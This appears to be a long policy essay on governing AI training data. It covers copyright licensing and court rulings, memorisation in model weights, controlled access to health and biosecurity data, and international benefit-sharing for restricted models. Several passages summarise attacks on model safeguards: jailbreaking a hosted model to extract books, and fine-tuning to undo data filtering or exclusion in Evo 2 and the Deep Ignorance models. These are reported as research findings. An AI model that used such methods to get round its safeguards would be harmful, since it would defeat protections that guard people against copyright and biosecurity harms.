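A developer can stop fetching articles when a retrieval licence ends, but a model trained on licensed articles retains what it learned and can stay in use unless the contract requires the developer to withdraw it. Attribution is also easier with retrieval, because the product can link to the article it fetched, whereas a trained model keeps no record of which text changed which weights.

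OpenAI names more than 20 publications as partners, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Hearst and titles from News Corp, but its account of the partnerships gives no prices, durations or permitted uses. The press has reported some terms. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that its parent's 2024 agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. It also reported that Amazon's 2025 agreement with The New York Times, which covers training and display, is worth $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered authors a three-year training licence at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher.

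These reports leave out much of what another publisher would want to know before negotiating, such as whether the publisher can audit the developer's use and what happens to the files and models when the licence ends. The EU summary does not fill these gaps, because a developer only has to state that it has licences and which media they cover.

The price also depends on whether a developer needs permission at all. In the United States that turns on fair use, an exception that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for some purposes. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes three important rulings:

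- In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that it had bought.
- Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it had no meaningful evidence that its AI would flood the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay.
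- In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 summaries from the database Westlaw. The court found harm to a developing market for licensing such summaries as training data, but noted that ROSS's tool, unlike a chatbot, does not write new text.

If Alsup is right, a developer can buy a paperback, scan it and train on it, so it has little reason to pay $5,000 for three years' permission. It might still pay for what fair use does not provide, such as clean files, an archive behind a paywall or today's news. If Chhabria's warning is correct, rights holders could charge much more. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for the New York court to rule on fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

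Under the ROSS ruling, each licence a developer buys can help the next plaintiff argue that unlicensed training harms the market for training data, because the licence is evidence that such a market exists. This may be one reason companies prefer to call these deals partnerships and keep the prices private.

### What Anthropic has to pay and destroy

Alsup did not excuse how Anthropic had obtained many of its books. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, the company had saved more than 7 million pirated copies in a "central library" and settled for $1.5 billion when it could have faced damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars at trial.

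Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the $1.5 billion settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that it was too small. It covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). The settlement comes to about $3,100 a book, or about $2,900 after the $101.6 million in lawyers' fees reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). About 350 authors opted out, and some of them are suing separately.

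Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files that the agreement covers, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Alsup had found the training itself lawful, so the authors had no ruling that Claude infringes their rights. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for the future. It releases the company only from claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025 and does not cover what Claude writes, so an author who accepted the money could still sue if Claude reproduced their book.

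Destroying the files helps authors less than it might seem. After training a model, a developer needs the text mainly to train the next one, and under Alsup's ruling Anthropic can replace the files by buying and scanning a copy of each book.

Deletion can also remove evidence. OpenAI (2025) told the New York court that it had removed two datasets, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022, and that GPT-3.5 was the last model it trained on books from the pirate library LibGen. According to the publishers' July 2026 filing, the authors suing OpenAI planned to seek penalties over the destruction of book data. A developer could avoid this conflict by keeping a list of titles and a fingerprint of each file, or by leaving a sealed copy with a neutral custodian until the case ends.

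### Do the weights contain the data?

Deleting a dataset does not change models already trained on it. In 2023, OpenAI gave artists a form to remove their images from future training datasets, and stated on it that its existing models "no longer have access to the data". Fortune (2023) objected that nobody can make a language model unlearn something.

OpenAI's statement is true in the sense that a model does not look up its training files when it answers. But US copyright law defines a copy as an object that holds a work in a form people can perceive, directly or with the help of a machine. A weights file could fit that definition if someone can extract the work from it.

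GPT-2's weights are too small to hold all of its training text. At two bytes each, its 1.5 billion weights take up 3 gigabytes, whereas the text took up 40 gigabytes and would still take up 10 if compressed to a quarter of its size. But this does not rule out the weights containing a copy of a particular article, especially one that appeared in the data hundreds of times.

Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a particular passage from the probabilities it assigns to each token. If it gives every correct token the probability p, the chance that it will reproduce 50 tokens in a row is p⁵⁰, which is about half a percent when p is 0.9 and about 61 percent when p is 0.99. Repeating the passage in the training data pushes p towards 1.

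In 2025, Cooper and colleagues used this kind of test on open-weight models and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The models they tested had not memorised most books. In early 2026, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly complete books from a hosted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after jailbreaking it. A model can therefore contain most of one book and hardly any of another, so a court has to consider each work separately.

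The New York Times argues that GPT-4 memorised at least one hundred of its articles, and likely millions more. OpenAI replies that the newspaper manipulated its prompts to force the model to repeat them. That objection is relevant to how often ordinary readers get a free copy of an article, and therefore to how much the newspaper loses, but it does not show that the text is missing from the weights. If a prompt contains only the opening of an article and the model, without web access, supplies the next 300 words exactly, those words must have come from the weights.

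Some studies test only whether a developer trained on a text. One, by a team that included Tim O'Reilly, tested 34 books from his publishing company and suggested that OpenAI had trained on material behind the publisher's paywall (eWeek's *AI Controversy*). The team had an obvious interest in the result. Even if the finding is correct, it does not show that the weights contain a copy of the books, because a model can learn from a book without being able to reproduce it.

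In November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store Getty Images' pictures. The rulings differ at least partly because only the Munich court had found that the model memorised the works.

If weights contain a copy of training data, a court may have grounds to order the developer to destroy them. The best argument for such an order is that a developer should not keep the benefit of data it took unlawfully, since a rich company can treat damages as a fee for using the data. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built from its users' pictures.

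The main argument against destroying a model is that it can be disproportionate to the infringement. Destroying GPT-4 over a hundred memorised articles would deprive all its users of the model, when the court could instead order OpenAI to pay for the articles and stop GPT-4 from reproducing them. Destruction is easier to justify for a small model that a company fine-tuned on one publisher's archive, because that archive accounts for most of the model's value.

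Neither blocking nor destruction would affect copies of an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 70B that people have already downloaded, and those copies would still contain passages from Harry Potter.

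## Sensitive datasets: conditions that follow the data into the model

Holders of hospital records or some measurements of dangerous viruses have to keep most people from seeing the data, whereas copyright disputes mostly concern text that many people could already read.

A holder may restrict a dataset because it exposes the people described in it, or because it would teach a model a dangerous ability. These reasons call for different terms. Patient records become safer if the holder removes names, publishes only averages, or trains a model that learns how a disease usually develops without memorising any patient. These measures don't help with a dataset showing which mutations make a virus spread more easily, because it names nobody and the general pattern is what a bioterrorist would want. Consent doesn't help either, because although a volunteer can agree to share their own genome, nobody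 can consent to the spread of a pandemic virus on everyone else's behalf.

### Controlled access to human genomes

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares many human genomes under controlled access. A researcher applies for the data, describes the project and names everyone who will use it. If NIH approves, the users agree in writing not to pass the data to anyone else and to destroy it when the project ends. NIH also sets security standards for the computers that hold the data. It bars access by institutions in the "countries of concern" listed in a Justice Department rule.

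In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed requiring similar protection for 11 kinds of human data from research it supports, including health records, proteins and face scans. Database operators would have to review each request in advance, verify who is asking and meet a recognised security standard. Registration alone would not be enough. Researchers could still publish data openly if participants had explicitly agreed to it and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low. AMIA, a medical informatics association, objected to sorting data by type, because the risk of identifying someone depends on what other data a user can link to the dataset.

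### When a model counts as a copy of the data

NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) extends these conditions to weights. It classes any generative model that approved users develop with controlled data as a "Data Derivative". Approved users may still build such models if NIH has approved the use, but they may share the weights only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. The notice also prohibits anyone from pasting controlled data into a public chatbot.

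NIH described the limits on sharing and keeping models as a temporary pause and asked researchers how to protect the data while sharing models.

The notice treats all generative models alike, regardless of how much they have memorised. That makes the rule easy to apply, but it puts a small model trained for one pass over a million genomes in the same category as a huge one trained for many passes over 200. NIH's December proposal suggests that future guidance could exempt statistics about many people, such as how common a genetic variant is. A trained model can resemble either those statistics or the original records, and only testing can show which.

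### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026, a researcher who asked to remain anonymous told the charity that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found three listings. At least one seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026). The data contained no names or addresses, and the charity believes that nobody bought it.

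UK Biobank's oversight committee traced the data to approved projects at Chinese hospitals (UK Biobank, 2026). In two of the three cases, the hospitals' lead researchers said someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank had required nearly all researchers to work on its own online platform since mid-2024, and it restricted downloads of individual records. But researchers could download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

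Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* describes new British government guidance on genomic data. The guidance uses the Five Safes framework: safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. UK Biobank had approved the projects, but it could not tell who was using each account and did not check the outputs.

UK Biobank closed its research platform. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* says this shut out more than 20,000 researchers. The charity had planned to reopen the platform in stages from September, with no downloads at first. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that it was still waiting for approval from the government and the health service's data controllers. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* promises manual checks of outgoing files, then automatic ones by early 2027.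 Honest researchers lost more than half a year of access because the charity had not built these checks earlier.

Removing names from a dataset protects people less than it seems to. GeekWeek's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci* summarises a Guardian investigation, which found that researchers had accidentally posted UK Biobank data online along with their code. One file gave the sex, birth month and hospital diagnoses of over 400,000 people. With a volunteer's permission, journalists found a matching record using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and a major operation they had undergone.

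This worked because a person's month and year of birth, combined with one uncommon operation, can be enough to single out their record. If 400,000 people were born evenly over 30 years, about 1,100 of them share any given month and year of birth. If one in 1,000 people has had a particular operation, only about one of those 1,100 records will match. UK Biobank says it has no evidence that anyone has identified a participant this way without permission.

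Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the UK Biobank case that oversight must continue after a researcher receives access. Continued oversight is even more important when the researcher trains a model, because someone checking outgoing files can recognise a table with one row per patient but cannot read a billion weights to see whether they contain one. Database operators who let researchers export models have to test what each model reveals.

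### Biosecurity data levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) proposes restricting a small part of biological data because of what a model could learn from it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) divides the data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). These are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Example |
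|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Genetic sequences |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Measurements of which species a virus can infect |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or evade immunity and treatment | Measurements of these traits |
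| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Measurements of variants with such changes |

BDL-0 data would have no restrictions. For data that researchers may take away, the provider could verify users, log downloads, limit download sizes and hide marks in the files to trace leaks. The most hazardous data would stay in trusted research environments, which governments would help fund. These work like the enclaves for model weights, so approved scientists take away only checked results. The weights of any model trained there on high-hazard data may not be removed. Health researchers already use such environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, but not for large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters.

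The levels are based on the assumption, which could be wrong, that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses thrive from sequences alone. If larger models can do this for the most dangerous traits, much of the relevant data will be in BDL-1, where it is hardest to control because so much is already public.

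The proposal covers only newly created data. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), others can still fine-tune models on what is already online. The levels would therefore work best against abilities that depend on experiments nobody has done yet. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some voluntarily leave out viral data based on their best guess.

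*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate proposal from the biosecurity group NTI|bio to restrict the biological AI tools themselves, with tighter access for riskier ones. Controls on data complement this approach because they can still make a model harder to extend after people have downloaded it, when controls on tools are useless.

### What Evo 2 did not learn, and what others taught it

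Evo 2 is a language model trained on genomes instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then did poorly at predicting how well different variants of human-infecting viruses function (their fitness). The protein model ESM3 also became noticeably worse at viral tasks when its developers excluded viral proteins. In both cases, the exclusion worked as intended in the released model.

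Some of the Bloomfield team then tested whether someone with the weights could undo it. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses and measured its perplexity on others it had not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. A model that always predicts the correct DNA letter with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and one that guesses at random among the four letters has a perplexity of 4. Fine-tuning lowered the perplexity and made the model better at predicting which variants of the virus that causes Covid-19 would escape immunity.

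The exclusion was therefore at least partly reversible. But these results compare the fine-tuned model with one that had seen no such viruses, which is a weak baseline. They don't show that the fine-tuned model could design a dangerous virus, or that it matched a model trained on the missing data from the start.

### Filtering hazardous text

A chatbot learns about biology from text, so its developer has to find the hazardous documents among hundreds of millions of harmless ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a filter with two stages:

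1. A program looks for words on a list of terms drawn from technical biology papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is over 90 percent of the total.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one contains the unwanted knowledge or just ordinary biology.

The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data, and another only on documents that passed the word list, which removed about 8 percent of documents from the main part of training and 9 percent from a shorter final part. For a third, the second filtering stage restored harmless biology documents in the final part, so only 5 percent were discarded there.

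The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards that developers add to open-weight models after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The tested models are small, and the unfiltered one scored only about 50 percent on the test, where guessing would give 25. It is therefore unclear how well filtering works on a frontier model, which might infer the missing facts from the biology it did learn. The attack also used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so a well-funded attacker could run a much longer attack.

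Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous text that someone supplies with the question, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The Evo 2 fine-tuning test doesn't necessarily contradict this study, because it measured any improvement in predicting viruses, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured whether their model could answer expert questions. Missing genomic data may also be easier to make up for, because a model trained on other organisms' DNA has already learned much of what it needs. Both results make access to the missing data important. If the data is freely available, a determined attacker can fine-tune a model on it or put it in the prompt. Bloomfield and colleagues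 argue that controlling this data would therefore make it safer to publish the weights of other models.

### Should conditions on the data bind the weights?

Weights trained on private data should carry the same conditions as the data if someone could recover a participant's record from them. To test for this, the developer can compare the model's error on participants with its error on similar people whose records it never saw. If the error is much lower on participants, the model has probably memorised some of their records. The developer also has to check the worst cases, because the average difference can be small even when one participant's record is badly exposed.

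Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It requires that, for any person and any set of possible models,

P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, including someone's record makes no result more than about 10.5 percent likelier. Developers achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the weights and by adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare diseases, where only a few records contain the useful information. UK Biobank plans to commission research on this and other ways to reduce the risk of identification. If a model has a strong guarantee of this kind, forcing its developer to delete it does little for the participants and wastes the research they volunteered for.

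Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning a dangerous ability, because the model can still learn the general pattern in the data. Extending a hazardous dataset's conditions to the model's weights protects people only if the model learned something from the data that others could not easily teach a model from public sources.

A vaccine researcher might need BDL-3 data to train a model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape existing vaccines. An attacker could use the same model. In a trusted research environment, she could train it and take out predictions that someone had checked. She could not send the weights to a vaccine manufacturer, and scientists elsewhere would need approval to verify her results. These limits are reasonable if the model depends on restricted measurements. If anyone could build an equally good one from public sequences, the limits would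 delay her but hardly anyone else.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This helps a researcher who needs that pathogen's data, but her model may also have learned from data on more dangerous related pathogens, and publishing the weights would release that knowledge permanently. The exemption also comes too late for vaccine work that has to happen before an outbreak. A better arrangement would let approved vaccine makers query the model at any time while it stays inside the secure environment.

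A federated health study raises a different problem. Each hospital trains the same model on its own patients and sends only the new weights to a coordinator, who averages them and sends the result back for another round. If hospital k has nₖ of the n records and its training gives a weight the value wₖ, the shared value is

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ.

Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 records and arrive at values of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 for one weight. The average, weighted by record count, is 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.27. Someone who sees only the average learns little about the smallest hospital, but the coordinator who computes it sees that hospital's 1.0 directly. A hospital's values for millions of weights could reveal something about individual patients, so the strictest conditions should apply to what each hospital sends, and the final model may need fewer.

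The NIH notice makes no such distinction. If the hospitals train a generative model on NIH's controlled data, every person who receives weights at any stage must be an approved user. This requirement is workable for a few American hospitals and sensible for the individual updates. But every hospital must also give up the final model when the project closes, even if tests find no trace of any patient in it. The notice does not cover hospitals that use only their own records. AMIA (2026) has asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. That would help researchers check one another's models but would not by itself let a hospital use one in care.

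NIH already allows one kind of genetic tool, the imputation server, to use controlled genomes without giving its users a copy of them. The server fills in the parts of a genome that a cheap test skipped by comparing it with a collection of controlled genomes. Users upload their data and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. In December 2025, NIH asked whether approved users should be able to run such servers themselves, if NIH or another federal agency funded or operated them. A hospital could similarly query a trained health model after a study ends without receiving a copy of it, as long as the host tested whether the model's answers revealed anything about the participants.

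## Benefit-sharing as a condition of access

Benefit-sharing means giving others a share of the use, resources or proceeds of a technology. Hospitals that pool their records to train a health model, for example, usually expect to use it afterwards. Countries have bargained for decades over the benefits from viruses and genes, and in 2026 governments, banks and agencies outside the United States began asking for a share in restricted AI models.

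A developer or government can share the benefits of AI in four forms:

- use of a model, through free or cheap accounts
- computing power, so that the recipient can run or train models of its own choice
- skills and local data, such as training for engineers or help with building a dataset in a neglected language
- a share of the proceeds, in money

These benefits suit different recipients. A rural clinic without engineers can use an account straight away but could not use a rack of chips, whereas a university that wants to train a Swahili model needs chips and data. Money can usually buy the other three, but not when the supplier restricts the model. For example, a foreign bank could not have bought an account with Mythos 5 at any price the day after the June order.

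### A duty or a bargain

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives one argument from fairness, that everyone in the world should share in the benefits of AI development because everyone bears some of the risk. It adds that many international agreements are better seen as deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries let foreigners collect plants, animals and microbes in return for a share of what the foreigners make from them.

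A bargain gives the supplier a reason to share benefits, but only with countries that have something it wants. A duty of fairness also covers countries that have nothing to offer, but it is hard to enforce.

### Three bargains over viruses and genes

Under a framework in place since 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) gives vaccine manufacturers access to influenza samples in exchange for a share of the benefits. Indonesia had stopped sending WHO samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus a few years earlier, because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to get. Countries continue to share samples under the framework, and a manufacturer that wants them signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of the pandemic vaccine it makes or reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable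 prices.

The framework has produced contracts in advance, which the world did not have for Covid-19. But the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, so nobody knows whether the doses would arrive. A manufacturer's contract also doesn't bind the government of the country where its factory is located. In 2021, both India and the European Union restricted exports of Covid-19 vaccines.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other pathogens. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which is hostile to the agreement, describes the formula in Article 12. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 percent of its total production and reserve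 the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

None of this is in force, because countries have not agreed on the annex that would define a participating manufacturer and set out how the exchange works. They missed the original deadline of May 2026 and ended another round of negotiations on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until then, and the United States has left WHO.

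The dispute is mostly about when companies have to accept the terms. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), wealthy countries want scientists to be able to use new pathogen data quickly and easily. They point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists put the Covid-19 virus's genome in a public database and vaccine development began almost at once. Some countries instead want a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with WHO. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that poorer countries want "ironclad guarantees" that they will get the resulting products. Both sides have a good case, since contracts can delay research when speed matters most, but companies have little reason to sign one once the data is public.

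The Cali Fund is an attempt at benefit-sharing without a contract. It asks companies that profit from genetic sequences in online databases to pay for conservation, with half the money meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The payment formula comes from a 2024 United Nations biodiversity summit. Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways* reports that a company should pay 1 percent of its profits or 0.1 percent of its revenue if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

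If a company may pick the cheaper rate, it owes the smaller of 1 percent of its profit and 0.1 percent of its revenue. Paying on revenue is cheaper whenever its profit margin is above 10 percent. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* (2026) cites an estimate that the 15 largest drug companies would owe $756 million on their 2025 results. One percent of their combined profits of about $161 billion would have been $1.6 billion.

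None of the 15 has paid. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that the fund had received a total of $10,588 by 10 November 2026, all from five small companies. The fund's designers had hoped for about $1 billion a year. At their October summit in Armenia, countries postponed the rules on who must pay, and how much, until 2028.

| Bargain | What countries give | What companies owe | Results by late 2026 |
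|---|---|---|---|
| WHO influenza framework | Virus samples | At least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10 percent of pandemic vaccine | Contracts, not yet tested in a pandemic |
| Pandemic Agreement annex | Samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens | Access for WHO to a target of 20 percent of production, at least half of it free | None; countries have not agreed on the annex |
| Cali Fund | Sequences already free online | 1 percent of profits or 0.1 percent of revenue, voluntarily | $10,588 |

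Payment into the UN biodiversity fund is voluntary. In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI says a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Drug companies also complain that the fund overlaps with existing laws, so they could pay twice for the same material. This criticism of the design is fair, but it hardly explains why they have paid nothing.

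### What carries over to models and data

The Cali Fund already applies to some AI companies. Sakshi Post's *Now, companies to use data from genetic resources to contribute* (2025) lists AI services related to genetic sequences among the sectors that should pay, and lists academic and public research bodies as exempt. The fund's first contributor was TierraViva AI, a British company, which gave $1,000.

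For other training data, timing matters most. A hospital group with unpublished records, or a broadcaster with an archive in a small language, can insist on terms before a developer gets the files. People who published on the open web have mostly lost that chance, much like the countries whose sequences are online. Those countries also have trouble proving which sequences are theirs, since only 16 percent of those in the main public databases include a country of origin. A model's weights contain no such label, so anyone who wants a share of the benefits from their data has to secure it in a contract before training.

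A fixed share of production could also carry over, but it would have to be a share of computing power. Serving a user doesn't use up the model, but it occupies chips that could have served someone else. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access* relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that in 2026 the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, partly because more users might leave too little computing power for the US government. A developer could promise to reserve, say, 5 percent of its capacity for public bodies in poorer countries, and an auditor could check that from its usage records.

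The analogy is weakest on leverage, because a vaccine maker needs samples of the virus that is spreading, whereas a developer seldom needs any particular country's data. Most governments would have to offer something else, such as sites and electricity for data centres. Australia may be able to do this, but a poor country with an unreliable power grid could not. Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training its models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

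### Proposals for sharing AI

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harm done by the AI that earned the profits.

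As a hypothetical example, a company might promise to donate 20 percent of any yearly profit above $500 billion. It would donate $20 billion if it earned $600 billion, and nothing if it earned $499 billion, a profit no company has ever reached. The high threshold makes the promise possible because shareholders may accept a cost that seems remote, but would oppose it once the company was earning that much.

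*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way for cases where taxation may not be enough to share the profits of a few dominant companies. Unlike a tax, it covers only companies that volunteer, so Landry's point about competitors also applies here. A signatory could keep its profits below the threshold by spending more or moving income to a company that had not signed. The clause also does nothing for a hospital that needs help with a cyberattack this year.

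*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of options, including sharing access to AI systems, the proceeds from AI, and resources such as computing power. The motives range from economic development to winning partners for international rules on AI. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Dennis and colleagues also think sharing may appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. That motive is more dependable than generosity, but countries acting on it would favour recipients who might become paying customers.

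An international body could share the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would pool its members' money to acquire or build AI systems and supply them to people whom developers serve poorly. One reason it gives for this poor service is that developers may restrict access to stop others from imitating their models, as Anthropic now does by blocking some regions to prevent distillation.

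Other proposals make access a reward for safety commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes sharing AI resources as an incentive for countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. Under one scheme it discusses, countries would need a certificate of compliance, which would require them to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes joint control of the most advanced AI, which raises its own custody problems, and would also distribute benefits among participating states.

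A sceptic can object that this secures promises from the wrong countries. A state that could not build a dangerous model gives up little by promising not to, while a state that could build one probably wants chips more than accounts. The objection is largely right about training but less so about hosting, because even a small country can rent out land and electricity for a data centre. Its promise to keep unlicensed training off its territory could therefore be worth the benefits offered in return.

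The reward also has to last. Suppose a country would get benefits worth B a year from access, and each year has a chance w of being the last, because the supplier or its government withdraws. Ignoring interest, the offer is worth

B / w.

If access is worth $100 million a year and has a 5 percent chance of being withdrawn each year, it lasts 20 years on average and is worth $2 billion in total. If the chance of withdrawal rises to 25 percent, access lasts four years on average and is worth $400 million. A government asked to give up a $1 billion national AI programme in exchange should accept the first offer and refuse the second. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a single sudden withdrawal can damage every later offer by making governments think withdrawal is more likely.

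### Who asked for Mythos and what they received

Requests for information about Mythos and access to it began within days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* reported that officials and bankers outside the United States feared they would learn less about the model than their American counterparts. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named three Indian payment companies that wanted to test their own systems with it. Major American banks already had access, and Retail Banker International relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic was preparing to extend it to European banks.

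European banks were still waiting for access in May, when OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5 as a close substitute, according to Payment Expert (2026). Competition between suppliers helps customers that one supplier has refused. It helps less when a government restricts access, because Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to the same export law, and OpenAI limited its next model at the US government's request a few weeks after its offer to the banks.

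On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 new members from more than 15 countries. Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* quotes Japan's finance minister as saying that her government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries, all friendly to the United States: eight in Europe, plus Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea.

 

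That list, which is incomplete, includes no African, Latin American or South-East Asian country. Anthropic's criteria partly explain this. New members had to meet its security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with limited places, but it also means that a small country's hospitals would seldom qualify, however badly they needed help. Those hospitals benefit when a member repairs software they also use, but not when the flaw is in a system only they run.

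The European Union negotiated for much longer. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access in late May. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that one unresolved question was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. An agency that uses a hosted model to search its code for flaws must show that code to the host, so it gives something valuable even if it pays nothing.

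The European Commission confirmed only in September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), although the Financial Times had counted the agency among the recipients in June. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. One unnamed source said Britain's AI Security Institute did not get it either, although the institute had been among the first outside the United States to test the original. Being one version behind can matter a good deal, because Mozilla found many more flaws with each new model.

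### After the June cut-off

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after the Glasswing expansion. The legal ban ended on 30 June, but Business Standard describes the Mythos access promised to foreign institutions as still unresolved afterwards.

The next cut-off could be easier to impose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider ways to verify users' nationality. In June Anthropic could not do this in real time, so the order also cut off Americans, which gave the US government a reason to end it quickly. With reliable checks, a government could exclude foreigners for months with little effect on its own voters.

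Some American politicians want firmer promises to allies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told an Australian newspaper that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Giving those four countries priority would help them, but not India or Brazil.

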